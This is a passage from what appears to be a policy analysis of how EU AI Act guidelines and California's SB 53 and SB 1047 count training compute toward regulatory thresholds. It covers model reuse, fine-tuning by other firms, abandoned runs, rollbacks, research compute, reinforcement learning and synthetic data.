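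The Commission and its advisers differ on how to count the compute used to train reused weights. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A developer can build one from models it has already trained. If it combines ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, adding their compute gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues proposed using the largest single figure instead, here 10²⁵ FLOP, because such a model draws on existing capabilities and doesn't necessarily gain new ones.

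They acknowledged that a developer could exploit this exception by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. It is also unclear why compute should be added together when a developer averages several models' weights but not when it places those weights side by side. The Commission's annex has no such exception, and in April the AI Office had named mixture-of-experts models as a case where the original models' compute should count. A developer that used only the largest figure would therefore depart from the Commission's method. The two approaches give the same result if all the experts began as copies of one model, because there is then only one earlier training history to count.

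The annex has no provision for counting less compute when a developer reuses only part of an older model. A developer that takes 20 of the model's 80 layers could argue for counting a quarter of its compute, but those 20 layers were trained together with the other 60, so counting the full amount is safer.

A product can also use several models without merging them, for instance by sending programming questions to one and everything else to another. Erben and colleagues would not add these models' compute together, because the arrangement creates no new weights. The annex doesn't mention this case, but separate totals seem right because each model keeps its own weights and lineage.

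### Fine-tuning another firm's model

Different rules apply when another organisation does the later training. The AI Act doesn't say what kind of modification creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes. Under the Commission's guidelines, which try to fill this gap, a firm that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

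The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much compute for a model with 100 billion weights as for one with 1 billion. A fixed threshold would cover firms that made modest changes to large models but not firms that transformed small ones.

Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is about a third of that, or 1.3 × 10²⁵. Under the Commission's approximation of six operations per weight per token, a firm would reach it by training all 405 billion weights on about 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on the scale of Meta's own would use less than 3% of the threshold compute.

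A firm that did pass the line would have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties. Llama 3.1 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the Commission presumes that a modified model has systemic risk if the original does. If the original were an ordinary general-purpose model, the firm's duties would cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. The firm could not use Llama's 2024 release to delay compliance either. Clifford Chance thinks the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model after August 2025, although it expects practical questions about how they would apply.

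#### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If the modifying firm can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model.

These fallbacks are usually stricter than a limit based on the original model's actual compute, because most models in each class took more compute than the class's threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold for the systemic-risk presumption. A firm that knew this could use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its modification, while the limit for a firm that didn't know would be about ninety times lower.

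So firms have a reason to ask for the figure when they negotiate a licence, or to work it out from published details. The number of weights and the amount of training data for Llama 3.1 are public, so a firm could hardly claim that it couldn't estimate the figure. The fallback matters mostly for models whose developers disclose neither.

#### Who is doing the modifying

Many developers let customers fine-tune a private version of a model by uploading examples, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It isn't always obvious in these cases whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The Commission says in a footnote that such cases need individual assessment, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

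If the developer runs a customer's fine-tuning job and keeps the weights, that suggests the developer is modifying the model, and the work would fall within the original model's lifecycle. This is another reason to doubt the family total, because a developer with 5,000 such customers would have to add up 5,000 unrelated private versions. By contrast, a firm that downloads open weights and fine-tunes them on rented accelerators controls the result. The company that rents out the accelerators has the hardware but makes no decisions about the weights.

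#### What the one-third rule misses

The April working paper had a further test that is missing from the final section on modifiers. The AI Office proposed adding the compute used for the modification to that used for the original model. The modifying firm would have had the systemic-risk duties if the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP, the sum was above it, and the firm could be expected to know the original model's compute.

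If a firm adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which the April test would have covered. Under the final guidelines, the modification is slightly less than a third of the original, so the firm normally has none of a developer's duties. The original developer isn't responsible for the other firm's training either. A model above the EU threshold could therefore reach the market without anyone assessing its systemic risk.

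If the firm added 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would pass the one-third threshold and become responsible for the modified model. The guidelines contain no special rule for this case, but the annex requires developers to count the compute used to produce the weights they start from, and it makes no exception for weights from another company. The total would then be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the firm would have to notify the Commission.

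A chain of modifications raises a similar problem. If one firm adds 20% to a model's compute and a second firm adds another 20%, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they add 40%. The guidelines don't explain how to treat such a chain.

Compute is also a rough measure of how much a modification changes a model. If an outside firm had given GPT-4o the extra training that may have produced o1, the compute used would probably have been far below the one-third threshold, despite the large improvement in the model. The European Commission could still find a significant change, since the threshold is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifying firms become responsible "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed one-third. A firm that relied on this statement would have a reasonable defence.

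### A "preceding foundation model" in California

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission's lifecycle. The text archived by AGORA counts modifications to a "preceding foundation model", which suggests that each release has its own total. If Base took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Chat another 2 × 10²⁵, Chat would be a frontier model at 1.1 × 10²⁶. Code would not be, because its 5 × 10²⁴ of further training would bring its total to only 9.5 × 10²⁵. In the EU, Chat and Code would be the same model.

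A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The statute doesn't define the phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Two companies could therefore reasonably treat similar updates differently.

The statute is harder to apply when another developer made the preceding model. Suppose a small company uses 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune an open model that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company's product is a frontier model if the original developer's compute counts, but if only the company's own compute counts, the total is a thousandth of the threshold.

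The statute's text gives good grounds for counting the original developer's compute. It includes the original training run without requiring that the same company carried it out, and "preceding foundation model" is broad enough to cover another company's model. The original compute also contributed to what the fine-tuned model can do, whoever paid for it.

The argument against is that SB 53's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person that "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power, and the small company has used only 10²³ FLOP. Treating it as a frontier developer would also conflict with the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies.

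The most natural reading is probably that the fine-tuned product is a frontier model but the small company isn't a frontier developer, and so has no duty to publish a transparency report. Although the definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run, those specifications describe how to measure the compute. To be a frontier developer, a person must still have used that compute.

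This reading creates a gap much like the one in the EU. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. Oddly, a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model might also have to publish a report when it releases a lightly fine-tuned version of someone else's, since the reporting duty covers any new frontier model that a frontier developer deploys.

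### The fixed line in SB 1047

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with fine-tuning explicitly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes the June 2024 version, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A firm that fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

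Below that line, the fine-tuned model was a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have needed safeguards against unsafe modifications, and a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The small company in the example above, with its 10²³ operations, would thus have produced a derivative and would not have become the developer of a covered model.

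For a model that only just passed 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's line was close to the EU's one-third. The two diverge for larger models because SB 1047's line was fixed, while the EU's scales with the original model's compute. If the original took 10²⁷ operations, a firm could have become a developer under SB 1047 by adding 3%, but in the EU it would have to add more than 33%. A fixed line is easier to apply because, once a firm has established that the original is a covered model, it needs to know only its own compute. The EU's fallback lines offer the same advantage, but only when a firm can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute.

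## Experiments, failed runs and restarts

Tracing a released model back through its checkpoints misses all the training that ended in weights nobody kept. Developers run many small experiments, abandon some large runs and lose hours of progress when machines fail. Most of this work probably doesn't count toward a model's compute total in either the EU or California, but the reasons differ between the two, and some cases are arguable.

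### How much computing goes into other work

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its language model of December 2024, puts the model's official training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The total excludes earlier research and ablations on the model's design, algorithms and data, and DeepSeek didn't say how much computing power they used.

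The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code, has measured both development and final training for its OLMo models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison and colleagues found that development had about half the environmental impact of the final training. They worked from electricity use, so the ratio is only a rough guide to FLOP. The largest models in the study had 13 billion active weights, and the ratio may differ for models many times larger.

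The estimates for commercial developers are much higher. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final runs of released models. It based the total on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, which put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which made the full research cost $2 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

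The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low figures give a total of about $130 million, and the high ones nearly $1.2 billion. Even the higher total is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The rest included spending on synthetic data and on models that OpenAI never released, as well as on experiments.

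Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. They estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed prices and utilisation.

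The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure covers only fees to outside companies, so its true share may be lower if it also did research on its own hardware. The article gives two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

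All these shares measure spending, and research jobs tend to get fewer operations out of each GPU-hour because of debugging, crashes and waiting between runs. If final runs account for 10% of spending and research achieves half their utilisation, the final runs perform about 18% of the operations. The shares also cover everything a company released over roughly a year, so multiplying one model's training compute by ten does not give its development compute.

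Including experiments could change which of two models counts as larger. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development probably used more. The main evidence is that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### What the two rules probably include

The table gives the likely treatment of five activities. The European Commission names only the first two in its annex, and SB 53 doesn't mention any of them, so the rest is inference.

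| Activity | EU cumulative count | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablations and scaling experiments | excluded | probably excluded |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | excluded | probably excluded |
| Large run abandoned for good | probably excluded | probably excluded |
| Filtering data that outlived an abandoned run | probably included | unclear |
| Steps lost in a rollback | unclear, safer to include | probably included |

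The EU column applies to the 10²⁵ threshold. The 10²³ test uses a narrower count, which excludes the first four rows. Only the rollback might still count.

### Lessons learnt by humans

The European Commission lets developers leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples include failed experiments in data generation and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques.

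A typical ablation fits this description. Researchers train two small models, one with extra computer code in its data and one without, and find that the first is better at reasoning. They add code to the data for the large run and delete both small models. In a scaling experiment, the developer might train models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, fit a curve to the results, and use it to choose the size of the large model. Both experiments inform the design of the final model, but no weights or data pass to it.

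A small model can contribute more to the large run than what the developer learns from it. If the developer starts the large run from one of the small models, the compute used to train that small model counts, as it does for any reused checkpoint. A small model also contributes more than lessons if it writes or selects training data for the large one.

The words "by humans" are harder to apply. A program can train 200 small models, pick the best learning rate and write it into the settings of the large run without anyone looking at the results. AI agents can also design and run experiments. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Under a literal reading of the annex, the exclusion wouldn't apply if an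 agent drew the lesson.

Under that reading, two developers could train identical models with the same learning rate and get different compute totals because a person chose the rate at one company and a program chose it at the other. The exclusion makes more sense if it covers knowledge but not material that goes into the model, such as weights or data. But the Commission wrote "humans", and its general rule includes anything that contributes to capabilities. A developer near the threshold should know how much of its experimental compute depends on the looser reading.

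The Commission's advisers, Erben and colleagues, made a similar recommendation for a different reason. They recommended ignoring discarded branches because these advance the field as a whole, much as earlier published research does. This comparison is weaker for companies that keep their results secret, since the benefit goes mainly to their own later models.

### Evaluations and red-teaming

The annex also excludes purely diagnostic work that doesn't enhance the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful or forbidden so that the developer can fix the problem. A developer could use 10²³ FLOP to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology without adding to the model's cumulative training compute.

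Test results often influence later training. If a developer evaluates ten checkpoints and releases the best, the released model is better than it might have been, but the evaluations only measured checkpoints that already existed. These evaluations probably still count as diagnostic, since almost every evaluation informs some decision and the exclusion would otherwise cover very little.

If red-teamers collect a million conversations with a model and the developer fine-tunes the model on them, the computation that produced the model's answers has contributed to training as well as testing. The answers then look like private synthetic data, and the Commission counts the computation used to generate such data. The fine-tuning also counts because it changes the weights, even if its only purpose is to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

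California's definition covers computing power used to train a model. Testing a finished checkpoint isn't training in any ordinary sense, and SB 53's list of later work includes only modifications to the model. Evaluations and red-teaming therefore probably don't count, though the same doubt applies to material that the developer reuses.

### Large runs abandoned for good

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model performs badly because of a design mistake, so the developer deletes the weights, corrects the design and starts again from random weights, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model is below the EU threshold only if the abandoned run doesn't count, because the two runs total 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

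Under the Commission's general rule, the first run arguably counts because the developer wouldn't have found the mistake without it. The Commission's examples of lessons learnt are exploratory projects and failed experiments, and a run whose model the developer meant to release is neither. The AI Act's recital also refers to activities "intended" to enhance the model, and this run had that purpose.

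In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system. They argue that excluding discarded branches would let companies omit substantial parts of development from oversight. A company near a threshold would then have a reason to describe compute-intensive work as a failure.

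The arguments for exclusion seem stronger under the current annex. If the developer kept only an understanding of the mistake, the failed run helped only through what people learnt from it, and the Commission sets no upper limit on the size of such work. The recital's intention test applies to "the model", and the failed run was meant to produce a different one. Restarting from random numbers also began a new lifecycle in the Commission's sense. Erben and colleagues also say to exclude failed experiments and discarded branches.

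A developer can therefore probably leave out a run that it has really abandoned. If the research team returns six months later to the checkpoint saved at 40%, the 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to reach that checkpoint count toward the new model's total. This makes it harder to disguise useful training as a failed run, but only if someone knows where the new run's starting weights came from.

The developer may already have notified the Commission about the abandoned run, because the duty to notify depends on the forecast. It would then make sense to tell the AI Office that the run has ended and to estimate the replacement run separately.

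In California, a failed run probably doesn't count either, but planning the run can make a company a frontier developer. A company that planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but stopped at 4 × 10²⁵ was a frontier developer while it intended to finish the run. The definition uses the present tense, "intends", so the company probably stops being one when it drops the plan, unless another model brings it under the law.

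### Data that outlived an abandoned run

A failed run can leave useful data. Before training, developers often filter web pages with a small model that scores each page for quality. If a developer deletes the failed run's weights but trains the replacement model on the same filtered pages, the filtering has contributed to the new model through the data.

The annex doesn't mention filtering. Erben and colleagues would exclude it as data preprocessing, but the Commission's general rule is broader than theirs, and no exclusion clearly applies. The filtering compute probably counts toward the replacement's total, while the abandoned training doesn't. If several models use the same filtered data, the annex has no provision for dividing the compute between them, so the cautious course is to count all of it toward each model's total.

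The developer could also use the failed 100-billion-weight model to filter 5 trillion tokens of new text by scoring them before discarding the model. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, so the scoring adds 10²⁴ FLOP. This raises the replacement's total from 8 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold. The 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that trained the failed model probably don't count toward this total, because the Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. A model that scores web pages has a similar role, but the Commission could reject this analogy.

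The training run may even have done the scoring itself, since a model's error on each document is a by-product of training. A program could use those errors to remove bad documents from the next run's data. The abandoned run would then have helped select the replacement's training data, as well as teaching the developer's staff something. Counting only the abandoned run's forward passes, about a third of its computation, would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the replacement to 10²⁵. A developer would then do well to ask the AI Office rather than rely on its own reading of the rules.

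SB 53 is no clearer about filtering than about synthetic data, but filtering is easier to describe as preparation because it only selects existing text.

### Steps lost in a rollback

Large runs rarely proceed without interruption. Meta's report on Llama 3 lists 466 interruptions in a 54-day period, most of them unplanned. If the last checkpoint was saved at step 100,000 and a machine fails at step 100,900, the cluster must repeat 900 steps.

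Developers sometimes roll back because training itself has gone wrong. On about 20 occasions while Google was training PaLM, a 2022 language model, the loss suddenly jumped. Each time, engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The computation between the checkpoint and the restart left nothing in the final weights, though the engineers learned from it where the problem lay.

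The best argument for leaving out the lost steps is that they contributed nothing to the released model's capabilities. The annex also excludes "recomputation of activations to save memory". Developers sometimes discard activations, which are intermediate results, during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating steps after a cluster fault is similar, since it solves an engineering problem and doesn't improve the model further.

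On the other hand, Article 51 refers to the computation "used for" a model's training, and the lost steps were used for that purpose. The recital counts computation used across activities such as pre-training, without excluding the parts that went wrong. Unlike an abandoned run, the lost steps were also part of the same pre-training run as the released model. The exclusion for recomputation may also be a poor comparison, because developers recompute deliberately to fit training onto their chips.

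Neither argument is decisive. A developer should probably include lost steps in the EU count, because leaving them out usually lowers the total only slightly. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3 despite the interruptions, and some of the remaining time went on restarting machines rather than repeating steps. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3. But a model with 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its final history would pass 10²⁵ if lost steps added another 3%, and the developer would then have to choose an interpretation and explain it.

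The developer could also make this choice without noticing, through its method of estimating compute. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and their average utilisation includes the lost steps, because the chips were running at the time. The Commission's shortcut of six operations per weight per token leaves them out if the developer enters only the tokens from the steps that led to the final model.

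A long rollback is harder to classify. If engineers discover corrupted data and go back from step 100,000 to step 50,000, they discard half of the training so far. The discarded half resembles an abandoned run, and the developer could argue for excluding its compute because only a lesson about the data was kept. But the released model still comes from the same pre-training run, so the case for exclusion is weaker than for a separate run that started from random weights and produced nothing that later models were built on.

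California's SB 53 includes "computing for the original training run" and doesn't require each step to have improved the model. Steps lost in a rollback, even a long one, easily fit that wording, so a compute total under SB 53 should normally include them.

### Whether research should count

The current rules could leave out most of a developer's research compute, even though that research clearly improves models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, doubling research compute would increase progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but researchers clearly need compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute.

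However, a company's progress is different from the capability of one model. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments to find a recipe, and another reads about it and copies it. Both then train the same model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting research compute would put only the first developer's model above the EU threshold, although the two models are equally capable and presumably equally dangerous.

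Research that contributes to several models is also hard to divide between them. If a 10²⁴-FLOP study improves four later models, the developer could assign the whole amount to each, a quarter to each, or everything to the first. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that basic research is a grey area and suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models. Dean and Larsen avoid the division by adding up a company's workloads by type. In one of their hypothetical disclosures, research into new capabilities takes 66% of the company's compute. Adding up workloads this way seems better for monitoring research, but it can't produce the per-model figure that both laws currently require, and legislators would need to write a separate rule for it.

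Counting research compute could also discourage careful work. A developer just below a threshold would have a reason to run fewer of the small experiments that catch mistakes before an expensive run, and fewer of the evaluations that find dangers before release. Casper and colleagues address the safety part of this objection by exempting work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security threats or training a model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify the exemption in a form that others could audit.

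Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training because its purpose is safety, since safety techniques can also make a model more capable. The Commission's approach avoids judging motives in most cases. It doesn't count red-teaming, because that is diagnostic, but it counts refusal training, because that changes the weights. Developers can apply this distinction more easily than a test based on purpose, though it doesn't exempt safety training.

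EconoTimes reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the same July week. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on such compute in 2024. If that share also held for Anthropic, safety work would use roughly 60% as much compute as all the final runs combined. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different companies and years, but it suggests that counting safety work could push some models over a threshold.

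## Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and helper models

Much of the computing behind a modern model goes to running models rather than updating their weights. A model writes answers and then learns from them, other models write or grade its training text, and a larger model may serve as its teacher. The EU counts most of this computing toward the 10²⁵ threshold, but not the training of the helper models. California's SB 53 mentions only reinforcement learning.

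### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer is teaching a model with 100 billion weights to solve maths problems. In one step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 500 problems, each attempt 10,000 tokens long. A program checks the answers. The training algorithm then compares the attempts at each problem and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely.

These 8,000 rollouts contain 80 million tokens. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per weight, so generating all of them takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training on a token takes about six operations per weight. If the update uses every rollout, training takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and generation is only a quarter of the total.

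Generation's share of the compute grows when the developer discards rollouts. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, the algorithm has nothing to compare. If that happens with three-quarters of the problems and the developer trains only on the rest, the update's compute falls to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and generation becomes 57% of the total.

Generation can take far more computation if the model searches before it acts. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, explored many possible continuations before choosing each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on the move took 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the weight updates would have missed 99.8% of the computation. They add that self-play is now emerging in language models.

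### How large this stage has become

Erben and colleagues cite an outside estimate, by Erdil, that post-training used about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the largest reasoning model (32 billion weights) took 68,500 GPU-hours to generate rollouts and 27,400 to train on them. Together, these make up about 8% of the GPU-hours in the model's final lineage. Reinforcement learning's share across the whole family was higher, at 17%, because that figure includes experiments, which used over 90% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning.

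Reinforcement learning's share of operations was much smaller. The trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which takes roughly 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at six operations per weight per token. Generating those tokens would take another 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pre-training on 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so reinforcement learning added perhaps 0.4%. Even if the generators wrote ten times as many tokens as the trainer used, reinforcement learning would have added only slightly more than 1%.

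The gap arises because a model writes its answers one token at a time, while training can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Morrison and colleagues also found that the accelerators assigned to training sat idle about 75% of the time while the generators worked. A developer that assumed the same utilisation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training would therefore overstate its FLOP many times over.

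There is also no standard ratio of generation to training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two language models adapted to Cantonese. It reports that in the main stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of the time per step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. In a shorter preliminary stage, weight updates took 41% of the larger model's time and generation only 23%.

The size of the whole stage varies just as much. The main stage for the Cantonese models took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for their continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, the released reinforcement-learning run took 763 of about 53,000 GPU-hours. Neither total includes pre-training the model that the developers started from.

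The largest reported shares are for Composer, a series of coding models from the software company Cursor. The marketing agency Digital Applied reports that Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than the pre-training of its base model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the training company DataCamp that Cursor's own work made up about 85% of the total compute. This is weak evidence, and the work included continued pretraining. But if the estimate is roughly right, Cursor used more than five times the compute behind the open model it started from, far above the one-third threshold at which the European Commission normally treats a modifying firm as a developer.

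A small experiment suggests that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared runs that used the same total compute but started reinforcement learning from different pre-training checkpoints. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as that total grew. Models thousands of times larger may behave differently.

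### Rollouts in the EU count

The compute used to generate rollouts almost certainly counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold, although the annex to the Commission's guidelines doesn't name them. Rollouts meet the Commission's general test because they contribute to the model's capabilities. They are also a kind of synthetic data, and developers usually keep them private. The developer should count the compute for rollouts it discarded as well as those it trained on.

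The narrower count for the 10²³ threshold includes only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which seems to cover the training passes but not the rollouts. However, Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase and include self-play, because it produces training signals for that particular model. The Commission never adopted their definition, but a developer just below 10²³ shouldn't assume that it can leave its rollouts out of the count.

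Generating the tasks can also take compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes making harder programming tasks during the training run as the model improved. For some tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model then had to rebuild it. The agent's computation helped improve the model, so it belongs in the EU total even though it produced no answers for the model to learn from.

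### Synthetic data and the samples nobody used

Under the European Commission's annex, a developer that trains on private synthetic data must count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for data it later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The Commission's reason is that the developer had to generate all 100 to select the 10.

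Counting discarded tokens can matter near the threshold. Suppose a model with 200 billion weights generates 10 trillion tokens, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer keeps the best trillion. If training the new model on all its data takes another 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Counting only the tokens kept would give 7.4 × 10²⁴, below it. The generator also runs forward passes on its input text, so a developer that uses a model to rewrite web pages should count the original pages as well as the new versions.

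The EU count excludes computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Publishing synthetic data can therefore lower a developer's count. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer to generate training data and filter problems for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this emitted slightly more carbon than all the final training runs. Since the institute publishes its training data, much of that computation would probably fall outside the EU count, while a company that did the same work without publishing the data would have to include it.

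A developer might try to use the exception by publishing its own data. The annex refers to a model trained on data that "is not publicly accessible", so the test most naturally applies at the time of training. Publishing the data a month later shouldn't lower the total. Publishing it the day before training seems to satisfy the wording but defeats the purpose. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could prevent this by still counting resources the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began. The Commission hasn't adopted such a rule.

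#### Discarded samples or a failed experiment

The exclusion for failed experiments in data generation creates a sharp cutoff. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps one counts the compute used for all 100, but if it keeps none, it counts none of that compute.

The difficult cases involve discarded batches of generated text. Suppose a developer tries five ways of prompting a model to write physics exercises and generates the same amount of text with each. It keeps the fifth batch and deletes the rest. The deleted batches could be failed experiments, or they could be four-fifths of a pool from which the developer selected the best material.

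The Commission's reason for counting all 100 samples suggests that all five batches count if the developer pooled them and ranked every exercise, because it needed the whole pool to make the selection. It also suggests that the first batch doesn't count if the developer read some of it, saw that the exercises were wrong and changed the prompt, because that batch only showed the developer what to fix. The same applies to later failed batches, as long as nothing from them entered the final data.

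Automated pipelines make this harder, because a program might generate a batch, test it on a small model and rewrite the prompt without anyone reading the results. The exclusion covers lessons learnt "by humans", so it would be safer to count batches that a program used to improve the next batch.

#### One dataset used for three models

As with filtered data, the annex has no rule for dividing the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset among the models trained on it. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate a private dataset and trains three models on it, the largest of which takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in weight updates. If all of the dataset's compute counts toward each model, the largest model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If a third counts toward each model, the largest model's total is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

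Counting the full amount for each model fits the guidelines better. The whole dataset contributed to the largest model's capabilities, which would be the same if the other two models didn't exist. The three models' totals then add up to more than the developer used, but this also happens when two models share a pre-training run, and neither threshold depends on the developer's combined total.

Dividing the compute among the models would also let the developer lower the first model's total later by training a fourth model on the same data, even a tiny one it never planned to release.

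Counting less compute is easier to justify when a model uses only part of the dataset. If the developer trained the smallest model on a random tenth of the generated exercises, it didn't need to generate the other nine-tenths to produce that sample, so counting a tenth of the compute seems reasonable. If it chose the best tenth, the full amount counts, just as it does when a developer keeps 10 samples out of 100.

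### A test based on the model's current state

Erben and colleagues proposed a different way of deciding which work to include. They ask two questions about each computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create inputs specific to the model, which depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. AlphaGo Zero's search counts under the second, because the positions reflected how well the program played at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another program.

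The compute used to generate most synthetic data doesn't count under this test. A developer can store a set of physics exercises and use it for several models, so Erben and colleagues compare generating it to preparing an ordinary dataset. They also argue that the compute per useful sample has no stable value, since one developer might keep one answer in ten and another one in a hundred. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital suggests this compute should count, because it names synthetic data generation.

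The second question is hard to answer when data is both tailored to one model and reusable. Cursor created harder tasks in response to Composer's progress, but another developer could train a different model on them. Rollouts can also be reusable, because a good solution to a maths problem can help many models. The test therefore requires a judgement about how much less useful the material would be for another model, while the Commission's rule depends only on whether the material is public.

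The proposal would also have let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together took less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asked for it. The Commission didn't include this exemption in the annex. The Commission's 30% margin applies to a developer's best estimate, so it doesn't clearly let developers leave out work they know should count.

### The Tülu 3 example

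Erben and colleagues tried their test on Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. One stage of that training used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't need a separate model to score answers during training.

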